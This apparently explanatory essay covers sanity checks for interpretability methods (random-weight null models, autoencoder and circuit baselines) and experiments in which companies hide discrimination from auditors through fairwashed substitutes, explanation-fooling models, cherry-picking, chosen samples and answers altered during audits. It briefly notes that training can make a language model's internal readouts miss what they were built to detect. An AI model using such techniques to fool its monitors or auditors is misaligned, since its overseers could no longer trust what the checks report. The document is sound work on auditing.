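A stable explanation can still describe something the system never learned. Researchers can check for this by running the whole procedure on a null model, a system they know lacks the mechanism, and seeing whether it still produces an explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what those people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests.

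The paper reproduces the effect with a copy of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found internal activity that correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the same activity also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance, and a correction wouldn't remove that result because it is real. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "terrible" still produce different activity, and the probe can learn to distinguish them.

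Testing against a model with random weights matters for any claim based on a probe. Suppose a developer reports that a probe on its model's activity detects deceptive statements with 90% accuracy. If the same procedure reaches 88% on a copy of the model with random weights, most of the accuracy comes from the wording of the statements, and the result is little evidence that the model learned to represent deception.

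### Calculating a p-value from null models

To decide whether a score is higher than null models would produce, an analyst can use a Monte Carlo test:

1. Choose a score for how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Run the full procedure on the real system and record its score.
3. Build $B$ null models, for example by drawing new random weights each time.
4. Run the same procedure on each null model, including any search or tuning.
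5. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real system.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models scoring at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If the real system were no different from the $B$ null models, each of the $B + 1$ systems would have a $1/(B+1)$ chance of scoring highest. This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 null models it is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 it is 1/101, or 0.0099. If three of the 100 score at least as high as the real system, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.040.

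The false alarm rate stays at or below the threshold for any $B$, so 20 null models are enough for one test. An auditor who examines 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of 0.05/12 or less for each, which takes at least 239 null models.

### Choosing a null model

A network with random weights is only one possible comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the null model to suit the claim and reporting the choice. Some of the options below keep a model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer.

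| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Embeddings kept, other weights random | Did the later layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers re-initialised | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Activity rotated at random | Does the result depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Labels shuffled | Would the method fit any set of labels equally well? |
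| Partly trained copy | Did the result appear only late in training? |

A poorly chosen null model can be too easy to beat, or impossible to beat. The random copy of BERT would probably pass a test with shuffled labels, because its activity predicts the true labels better than chance but can't predict shuffled ones. A simple linear probe can't beat a null model made by rotating the activity, because rotation preserves everything it can use and the probe's score stays the same. Rotation is still a sensible check on a claim about one neuron.

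The BERT demonstration applied the Monte Carlo test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models each. Probes for sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of this information is already in the words, and random layers pass it on. The other layers may therefore contain it too, but the probe's score is not evidence that they computed it.

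The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above its null models. That rules out luck, but it doesn't mean the layers added much, because random networks can score so similarly to each other that even a small gain is many standard deviations. A developer who reported only the final probe's score would credit the layers with knowledge that mostly came from the embeddings.

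### Saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made the idea well known in AI research with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, one block at a time, starting from the output. After each step they redrew the saliency map for the same picture of a bird. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as the weights are replaced.

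Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. The bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, although the ranking of pixels by their signed scores soon had no correlation with the original. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a reference image, so the shapes in the picture can remain visible whatever the gradients are.

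Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but were no more accurate than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model, also produced pictures similar to some of the maps. It would highlight the outline of a bird, so someone who sees that outline in a map could wrongly conclude that the network recognised the bird.

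Later researchers confirmed part of this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, produce different maps when the network's weights are randomised, though the results depend on how the analyst randomises them. Other researchers designed methods to pass the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes maps that multiply the input by the gradient, so that the outline of the input mostly disappears when the network has random weights or was trained on shuffled labels.

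### What passing does not establish

Researchers sometimes read too much into a pass, which shows only that the explanations change when the model's weights do. Software that drew random dots, using the weights as the seed, would pass easily because any change to the weights would give a completely different picture, but the dots would explain nothing about the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes this mistake when it randomises an image classifier's weights, finds that the maps change, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

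A method can also pass without helping a regulator tell acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. In Anders and colleagues' example, the chart of weights that hid a bank's reliance on gender would pass, because it would change if the weights were random. To find out whether a method can expose discrimination, an examiner has to try it on models that discriminate.

Better results on a trained model than on random networks don't show that the model uses the information a probe reads. They also don't rule out other explanations that fit, a problem known as non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing the false discoveries this test catches "a low bar". But a method that fails the test can't support any claim about what the model learned, so the test is worth running first.

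### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether people or language models can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of a feature based on texts that activated it. To score the description, the researchers marked words in other texts and had a language model use the description to judge which marks were correct.

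Trained and random networks often got similar scores, especially among the larger models. The researchers also ran a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, which left nothing consistent to describe, and scores fell to near chance. The scoring method can therefore detect that a feature has no pattern, but it can't determine whether a pattern came from training.

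Features from the random networks mostly responded to single words or parts of words. One feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The automatically generated description of this feature was about people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. An overseer who read only the description might think the network had a concept of authority.

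A simple count-based measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random ones they stayed specific to a few. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, but they argue that high average scores are not enough to show it.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

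*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. One baseline froze the encoder at random values, and another froze the decoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to the random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

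The headline results look bad for trained autoencoders. On how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, a random baseline scored 0.87 and a trained autoencoder 0.90. On detecting a concept, such as sentiment or language, from a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On editing facts they were 0.73 and 0.72. But the last two comparisons use different baselines, as the results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B show:

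| Autoencoder | Variation in activity reproduced | Detecting concepts | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained autoencoder at detecting concepts, where guessing scores 0.50, but it was poor at editing. The editing score averages two measures: whether an edit changes the intended fact, such as which country Paris is in, and whether it leaves other facts alone, such as which language people there speak. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall, so the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is barely better than no edit.

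The soft-frozen decoder edited as well as the trained one, but it isn't purely random. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which can raise the direction's similarity to an unrelated feature to about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the editing score fell but was still 0.68, so the movement may not account for the whole result.

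With three training runs for each version, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. Learning therefore improves the scores, but often only slightly. Without the baseline, a developer could present a score of 0.69 as evidence that its autoencoder had found the model's real features.

The researchers also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If deception is rare in a model's activity, an autoencoder could miss it and still reproduce the activity well.

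Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of autoencoders. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training 20 null models as baselines would take about ten days.

### Random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests six circuits from earlier research. Two came from networks that researchers had built by converting a program directly into weights, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained networks and include circuits for the story and year tasks in GPT-2 Small. An ideal circuit would perform as well as the full model, contain all the information relevant to the task, and have no unnecessary edges.

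| Circuit | Performs like the model | Contains all relevant information | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Story task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year task | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the story circuit and 50% from the year circuit with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

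Those are strict standards, so the researchers also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. They varied the size of the random circuits, whereas Mahale's were the same size as the real ones. The story and year circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so the search had clearly found something, even though the result wasn't a clean mechanism.

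Disabling a circuit and measuring the damage was a less reliable test. When the researchers replaced signals with those from an altered sentence, disabling the entire model did less damage on the story and year tasks than disabling the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the signals to zero.

The first two strict tests are also easier to pass with less data, because a circuit passes unless the data reveal a difference. Under the first test, a circuit is acceptable if it outperforms the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. Suppose the true figure is 30%. With ten examples, a test at the 5% level would detect the problem only about 15% of the time, compared with about 90% for 200 examples. A developer could therefore improve a circuit's chances of passing by using fewer examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

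### Evidence from the wrong case

A similar control can test whoever reads the explanations. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, act as an auditor. It wrote ten reports on each of 60 AI policy passages, using a different set of evidence for each report. Some sets contained internal readouts from a second model, Gemma-2-2B, as it processed the passage, including the labels of active autoencoder features. In the control condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and the auditor did not know this.

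The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence (9.65 vs. 10.13 citations per report). It cited 96% of the available feature labels when they came from the wrong passage and 93% when they came from the right one.

Human reviewers wrote reference answers from the passages before seeing any reports. They then scored 240 reports from 1 to 5, where a high score is good for everything except misuse of evidence:

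| Evidence | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The reviewers noticed the problem and gave all 60 control reports the worst possible score for misuse. But they rated 39 of those reports at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor could still read the passage. Only 3 of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have accepted most of these reports, along with citations unrelated to the case.

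The passage contained the answer, so even the correct internal evidence could add little. In an audit of a model's hidden behaviour, the auditor would have no such text to rely on, and irrelevant evidence could distort the conclusions more. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would be fooled. The reviewers could compare the reports with reference answers, which a regulator usually lacks. The only auditor was a small model, and a stronger one might have noticed the mismatch. A regulator could test whether its own auditors notice such mismatches by occasionally inserting evidence from the wrong case into its reviews.

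## Experiments in which explanations are deliberately manipulated

A company can hide discrimination from a regulator by supplying a misleading explanation, altering its model so that a standard method produces one, selecting the most convenient of many true explanations, or controlling the records and answers the auditor sees. Researchers have played the part of the company in each case and measured how much unfairness they could hide. Some have also tested ways to detect the manipulation.

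Most of these experiments measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 50% of men and 30% of women, the gap is 0.20.

### Substitute models that look fairer

One way to explain a complex model is to train a simple model, such as a short list of if-then rules or a weighted sum, to imitate it, and show people that instead. The simple model's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the original. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) tested whether a simple model could have high fidelity and still look much fairer than the model it imitated.

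They used census records from 1994 to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and records of criminal defendants in Florida to predict who will reoffend within two years. For each dataset they trained a random forest and searched for rule lists that matched its decisions about a group of people who might complain. The table gives the best list with at most half the original gap.

| Data | Groups compared | Gap in the original | Gap in the substitute | Fidelity |
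|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A tool that ranks features by their influence put gender second in the original income model and last in its substitute. In the reoffending case, race fell from fifth in the original model to thirteenth in the substitute. The reoffending result is less worrying because the substitute disagreed with the original on one defendant in four, so an auditor who required 90% fidelity would have rejected it.

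Explanations of single decisions were easier to manipulate. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had placed in the lower bracket. For each woman, they found a rule list that agreed with the model's decision and had no gap between the two groups among similar people. Each list had to reproduce only one decision. A rule that put everyone in the lower bracket would do that and would also treat both groups equally.

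In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues extended the experiment to four datasets and four definitions of fairness. They again looked for substitutes with at most half the original unfairness, this time using weighted sums.

| Data | Gap in the original models | Fidelity of the fairer-looking substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Response to bank marketing | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
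| Reoffending | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
| Credit card default | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

The credit card result means little, since those models had hardly any gap to hide. The others are more serious, and some arithmetic explains why high fidelity leaves so much room. Suppose the smaller of two groups makes up a share $\pi$ of the population and the original model has a gap of $\Delta$. A substitute can remove the whole gap by changing a share $\Delta$ of the decisions about the smaller group, which is only $\pi\Delta$ of all decisions. Its fidelity can therefore be as high as

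$$1 - \pi\Delta$$

Women make up about a third of the income data, so a substitute for a model with a gap of 0.17 could look perfectly fair and still agree with the original about 94% of the time.

A fidelity figure also needs a null model for comparison. If a lender rejects 90% of applicants, the rule "reject everyone" has 90% fidelity and a gap of zero, but it doesn't explain how the lender chooses.

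In the 2021 experiments, testing manipulated substitutes on new people mostly failed to expose them. Although the company had tailored each substitute to a particular group, its fidelity and apparent fairness were similar for people the company had never seen. Updating the model didn't reliably expose the substitutes either. One substitute for a neural network had a fidelity of 95%, and its fidelity to three other kinds of model trained on the same income data was still 93% to 95%. The four models had almost the same accuracy and probably agreed about most people, which would help explain the similar results. In some other cases, a substitute's high fidelity did not carry over to other models.

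As a more informative check, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the smallest and largest gaps among all substitutes that reach a given fidelity. The range was wider for income than for reoffending, and the income substitutes were also easier to manipulate. If the range includes zero, a fair-looking substitute is no evidence that the model is fair, even if the company built the substitute honestly.

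Explanations can also mislead people with relevant expertise. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, studied substitutes that closely match a model but rely on different, innocent-looking features. In their study with domain experts, such explanations could raise trust in a model that the experts had good reason to distrust. Experts who see only the substitute have nothing to check it against, so their knowledge of the subject gives them little protection.

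### Detecting a manipulated substitute

Even an honest substitute can hide some unfairness. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, derive how much. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of two groups that the original model approves, so that its gap is $\Delta_B = p_0 - p_1$. In group $a$, the substitute approves a share $T_a$ of the people whom the original approved and a share $F_a$ of the people whom the original rejected. The substitute's gap is then

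$$\Delta_I = (T_1 - F_1)\,\Delta_B + (T_0 - T_1)\,p_0 + (F_0 - F_1)(1 - p_0)$$

If the substitute makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the last two terms are zero. Suppose it keeps 90% of approvals in each group and turns 10% of rejections into approvals. Its gap is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the original, so a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.16. Random errors alone can cause this reduction, without any manipulation.

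Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely as long as the original model is unfair. This is a little too strong, because an honest substitute whose errors happen to differ between the groups can also overstate the gap, a case the theorem excludes by assumption. But an auditor can still use the formula to decide what to look for, because a company that wants to shrink the gap further has to use the last two terms.

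The next table shows this for an invented lender with 100 applicants in each group. The original model approves 50 people in group A and 30 in group B.

| | Honest, A | Honest, B | Manipulated, A | Manipulated, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals turned into rejections | 5 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejections turned into approvals | 5 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Approvals by the substitute | 50 | 34 | 40 | 40 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

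The manipulated substitute has no gap, yet it has the same fidelity as the unmanipulated one in both groups. All its errors count against group A and in favour of group B, which reveals the manipulation.

Shamsabadi and colleagues' detector, FRAUD-Detect, measures this difference. It calculates the substitute's error rates separately for each group and combines the differences into one score, which is zero when the groups match. The auditor flags the substitute if the score exceeds a threshold. In one test on the reoffending data, halving a substitute's gap quadrupled its score.

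They also tested a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay below the threshold. For a model with a gap of 0.214, the company could present a substitute with no gap when the threshold was 0.2. When the threshold was 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 0.107, about half the true one. A stricter threshold therefore limits the manipulation without preventing it, but it will also flag honest substitutes that happen to be less accurate for one group. The main results are scores, which don't show how often an auditor would accuse an honest company or miss a dishonest one.

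A more basic objection is that an auditor doesn't need FRAUD-Detect to find the discrimination. To run it, the auditor must have the original model's decisions about a set of people and know which group each person belongs to. That information is enough to calculate the gap directly, without the substitute. The detector is still useful for showing that a company tried to mislead the auditor, which may matter in court. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that an examiner who can query the system doesn't need the company's explanation.

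### Models trained to mislead an explanation method

An auditor who distrusts the company's explanation can run LIME or SHAP on the company's model, but the company may have designed the model to produce misleading results. Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated against real people while LIME and SHAP attributed their decisions to harmless features. The models decided by gender alone in a German credit dataset, and by race alone in the Florida records and a dataset on crime in US communities. The attack worked because LIME and SHAP rely on artificial records that often look unlike real ones, so a model can discriminate on the real records and use harmless features on the artificial ones.

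In 2019, Heo and colleagues altered trained image classifiers so that their saliency maps highlighted different parts of the picture, with little loss of accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in the same year that changing the picture could also manipulate the map. Using a geometric argument, Anders and colleagues explained that gradient maps are vulnerable because real images leave most of a network's slopes undetermined.

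Insurers often use another kind of explanation, the partial dependence plot, which charts a model's average output as one feature varies. To draw one for drivers' ages, the software sets everyone's age to 18 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 19, and so on. Some of the resulting records are impossible, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2025) exploited this using data on car insurance claims and the Florida records. They altered models so that the plots concealed discrimination, while almost all the predictions for real people stayed the same. Training can also make a language model's internal readouts miss what they were built to detect.

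All the attacks on tabular models depend on artificial records, so one defence is to judge explanations using only real records. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quality measure called AXE that does this. Suppose an explanation ranks income as the most important feature in a model's decision about an applicant. AXE finds the people whose incomes are closest to the applicant's and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about the applicant. If income is irrelevant to the model, these people will have received a mixture of decisions, and the prediction will be poor.

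Rawal and colleagues recreated the attack by Slack's team in ten versions. For each, they wrote correct explanations, which ranked the protected feature first, and misleading ones, which ranked a harmless feature first. AXE gave the correct explanations a higher average score in all ten versions. Two older measures, which alter features and record how much the output changes, failed in three and seven versions respectively. Like LIME and SHAP, these measures depend on artificial records, so a model that misleads LIME and SHAP can also mislead them.

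The scores were also far apart, at least 0.95 for correct explanations and between 0.68 and 0.77 for misleading ones. However, the models in this test used only one feature, so the correct explanation predicted their decisions almost perfectly. If a model used ten features, the most important one might score no higher than 0.7 by itself. An auditor who had only the company's explanation and a score of 0.7 could not tell whether the explanation was misleading or the model was complicated.

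AXE also measures which features predict the model's output, and these may differ from the features the model uses. In the earlier example of the lender with two identical salary columns, AXE would give the same score to an explanation based on either column. The same problem affects proxies for protected features. If postcode predicts a model's decisions nearly as well as race does, an explanation that cites postcode will score nearly as well as one that cites race, even if the model uses race directly. The test also does not show how AXE would perform if a company designed its model to defeat it.

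Scores for individual predictions can be coarse as well. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, AXE gave four explanation methods scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with SHAP the highest. Each score was based on five neighbours, so the top two methods differed by only one neighbour.

### Choosing among valid explanations

A company can also mislead by choosing which counterfactual explanation to give. These are statements of the form "you would have received the loan if...", and many can be true of the same decision. Suppose a woman's application would have succeeded if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years, or if she had been a man. A lender that gives her only the first explanation hides the discrimination, even though the explanation is true.

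Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking as reporting an explanation that is not the best available under the provider's own criterion. This makes it possible to check, but only if the criterion is fixed in advance. They give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job who earns €25,000. Two of the changes that would have led to approval are:

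| Change | Features changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, and male | 2 | 1.04 |
| €1,000 more income, a permanent job, and one year older | 3 | 1.02 |

The lender has to report the first explanation, and reveal that gender matters, if its rule is to change as few features as possible, but it can report the second if its rule is to minimise the distance after putting all features on a common scale. Both rules are standard, so a lender that chooses between them after seeing the results can defend whichever explanation it prefers.

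Hinns and colleagues then tested detection on the income data. Their imaginary provider generated ten candidate explanations for each person and avoided choosing any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. At first the auditor had the model, the code and all the random seeds, and could regenerate every candidate. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original record, the auditor could see that it had often rejected a closer one. When it claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest features, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases because many candidates tied. Eight of the first 100 cases revealed the manipulation.

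At that 8% rate, a random sample of ten cases would miss the manipulation about 43% of the time ($0.92^{10}$), and the auditor would need 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one manipulated case. A modestly larger sample therefore helps a great deal, provided that the auditor has all the candidates. The provider could still have tried other methods or seeds without reporting them.

Detection was much harder without the seeds, because the auditor could only check whether the reported explanations looked worse than unrestricted ones would. The researchers ran the procedure with many different seeds, with and without the ban on sensitive features, and compared the average number of features changed across 500 people. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs, the cherry-picked explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because the search program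 stops at the first explanation that works, and ruling out some features can steer it towards a simpler one.

Hinns and colleagues describe cherry-picked explanations as statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, but their figures suggest a real difference. A split as uneven as 25 to 75 would be very unlikely if cherry-picking had no effect, and an auditor with 100 pairs of runs could detect it. But an auditor normally receives one submission. If they compared it with one run of their own and suspected whichever changed more features, they would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

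Manipulation usually can't be detected from the explanations alone, because some model and some procedure could have produced almost any of them. The exception is when the company claims to use a simple model. Suppose a lender says its model adds up a fixed number of points for each feature, but rejected applicants compare letters and find that men were told to earn more than €50,000 and women to earn less. In such a model, higher income can't raise the score for men and lower it for women, so the lender's account must be false.

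### Choosing the records an auditor sees

Some audits measure unfairness directly from a sample of a company's records. If the company picks the sample, it can pick one that looks fair. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied how fair a company could make the sample look before statistical tests revealed that it was unrepresentative.

The researchers measured fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions divided by the higher. For a lender that approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.6. Regulators often look for at least 0.8. The researchers tried several ways of constructing samples from seven datasets and applied seven tests to each sample, treating it as manipulated if it failed any of them. The table gives the highest ratio among samples that passed all seven tests.

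| What the model predicts | All records | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (1994 census) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

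A company could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected on three of the seven datasets. Two started fairly close to 0.8, so small changes were enough. The third, on bank fraud, started at 0.35. Only about 1% of its cases are positive, so a 10% sample of 20,000 records contains about 20 positives, and swapping a few can change the ratio substantially. When positive decisions are this rare, even an unmanipulated sample gives a poor estimate.

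On the other four datasets the tests worked quite well. A company with a ratio of 0.30 could make it look better, but not acceptable. The tests also rejected all but 5 of 10,000 samples from an earlier manipulation method that was not designed to evade them. The tests worked less well on photographs. For three image classifiers with ratios of about 0.35, samples of 10% could usually reach at least 0.95 undetected, while samples of 20% reached between 0.4 and 0.7.

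Honest companies can fail the tests too. Each test has a 5% false alarm rate, so if the seven were independent, an honest random sample would fail at least one of them about 30% of the time ($1 - 0.95^7$). They overlap, so the true rate is probably lower, but it could still be well above 5%. A dishonest company can avoid failing by running the tests privately and discarding any sample that fails, which makes the tests' error rates much less meaningful. The researchers' imaginary company did this, drawing 100 samples at each step and keeping the best one that passed.

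As with FRAUD-Detect, the test is partly redundant once the authority has what it needs to run it. To check whether a sample is representative, the authority needs the full dataset, and it could then calculate the ratio on all the records. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the company choose the sample freely. An auditor who draws the sample at random prevents this form of manipulation, as long as the company hasn't altered the records.

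### Changing the answers during an audit

An auditor can avoid all these problems by querying the model directly, but only if the company gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. The best-known precedent for cheating on such a test is Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A company with an online service could similarly change its answers if it recognised the auditor's queries. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which makes this easier.

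An auditor who knows some of the right answers might be able to catch a company that changes its answers to look fair. Suppose the auditor has labelled cases, such as posts that a content filter should clearly allow. The company's changes will make some of its answers to these cases wrong. Honest companies' models also make mistakes, so the auditor allows a certain error rate and becomes suspicious if the company exceeds it.

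The auditor has to keep the labelled cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can submit a set that is both plausible and fair. At least one such set must exist unless the auditor believes from the start that a fair model is impossible. The same argument applies to any published detection rule, including FRAUD-Detect.

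With secret labels, detection depends on how unfair the correct answers are and how many errors the auditor tolerates. If the correct answers show no gap between the groups, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation, because making the answers fairer doesn't make them less plausible. If the correct answers are as far from fair as the tolerance allows, detection is certain. Between these extremes, the researchers' formula implies that the probability of detection approaches 100% as the number of queries grows.

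That is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every set of answers within the tolerance is equally likely to come from an honest model. In a large audit, nearly all of those sets are so close to the limit that a small change would push them over it. A real company whose honest answers are well within the limit would have more room to cheat.

The experiments support this suspicion. Using census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, the researchers found that a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points if the auditor did not check for errors. They then set the tolerance to the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. With a model that detects smiles, the company could no longer hide any unfairness. In the other three cases it still could, even with the largest audits.

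Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can be strict. On harder tasks, manipulation can be difficult to tell apart from ordinary mistakes. Removing a gap of 0.10 between two groups of equal size requires changing only 5% of the answers, and honest models in these experiments were wrong about 10% to 20% of the time. Making the audit stricter isn't a simple solution, because honest companies could fail it too. The theory guarantees that an honest company passes only by assuming that its answers fall within the tolerance. With the tolerance used in the experiments, an honest company could fail merely because its model was less accurate than the best one available.

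### Why a larger sample does not remove manipulation

Manipulation introduces a bias in the company's favour. Like the error from a poorly chosen specification, this bias stays the same however many records the auditor collects.

The manipulated substitute in the earlier table approves 40% of both groups, although the real model has a gap of 0.20. An auditor who applies the substitute to 200 people from each group will estimate a gap near zero, with a 95% interval of about ±0.10. With 20,000 people from each group, the interval shrinks to about ±0.01. The larger study measures the substitute more precisely but gives no new information about the real model. In the 2021 fairwashing experiments, substitutes built for one set of people likewise continued to look fair on another.

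Larger samples helped in some of these experiments. An auditor detected cherry-picking with 100 counterfactuals but not with ten, and samples of 20% left less room for manipulation than samples of 10%. In both cases the auditor could compare the company's evidence with the complete set of candidate explanations or the full dataset, so extra data made discrepancies easier to see. When the auditor's own information was less exact, as with the labels for difficult tasks, some manipulation remained hidden even after 5,000 queries. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a few hundred records that the company did not select and answers that it could not alter than from many thousands that the company supplied.

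## How explanations are used as evidence now

Some companies must legally explain automated decisions, and AI developers cite explanations of their own models to argue that the models are safe. The EU's AI Act and US credit law both require explanations but don't state how accurate or stable they must be. Developers' safety reports contain more measurements, but the developer usually chooses the method, runs the tests and decides what to publish.

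### Legal duties to explain

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A company that develops one must keep technical documentation covering the points in Annex IV. Point 2(b) covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, what the system is meant to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters. Point 2(e) covers the human oversight the system needs, including technical measures that help users interpret its output. A bank could include the lending chart under either point, and Mahale's contradictory statements about circuits were written for this kind of documentation.

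Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, and know that they may tend to trust that output too much. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, if they think the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

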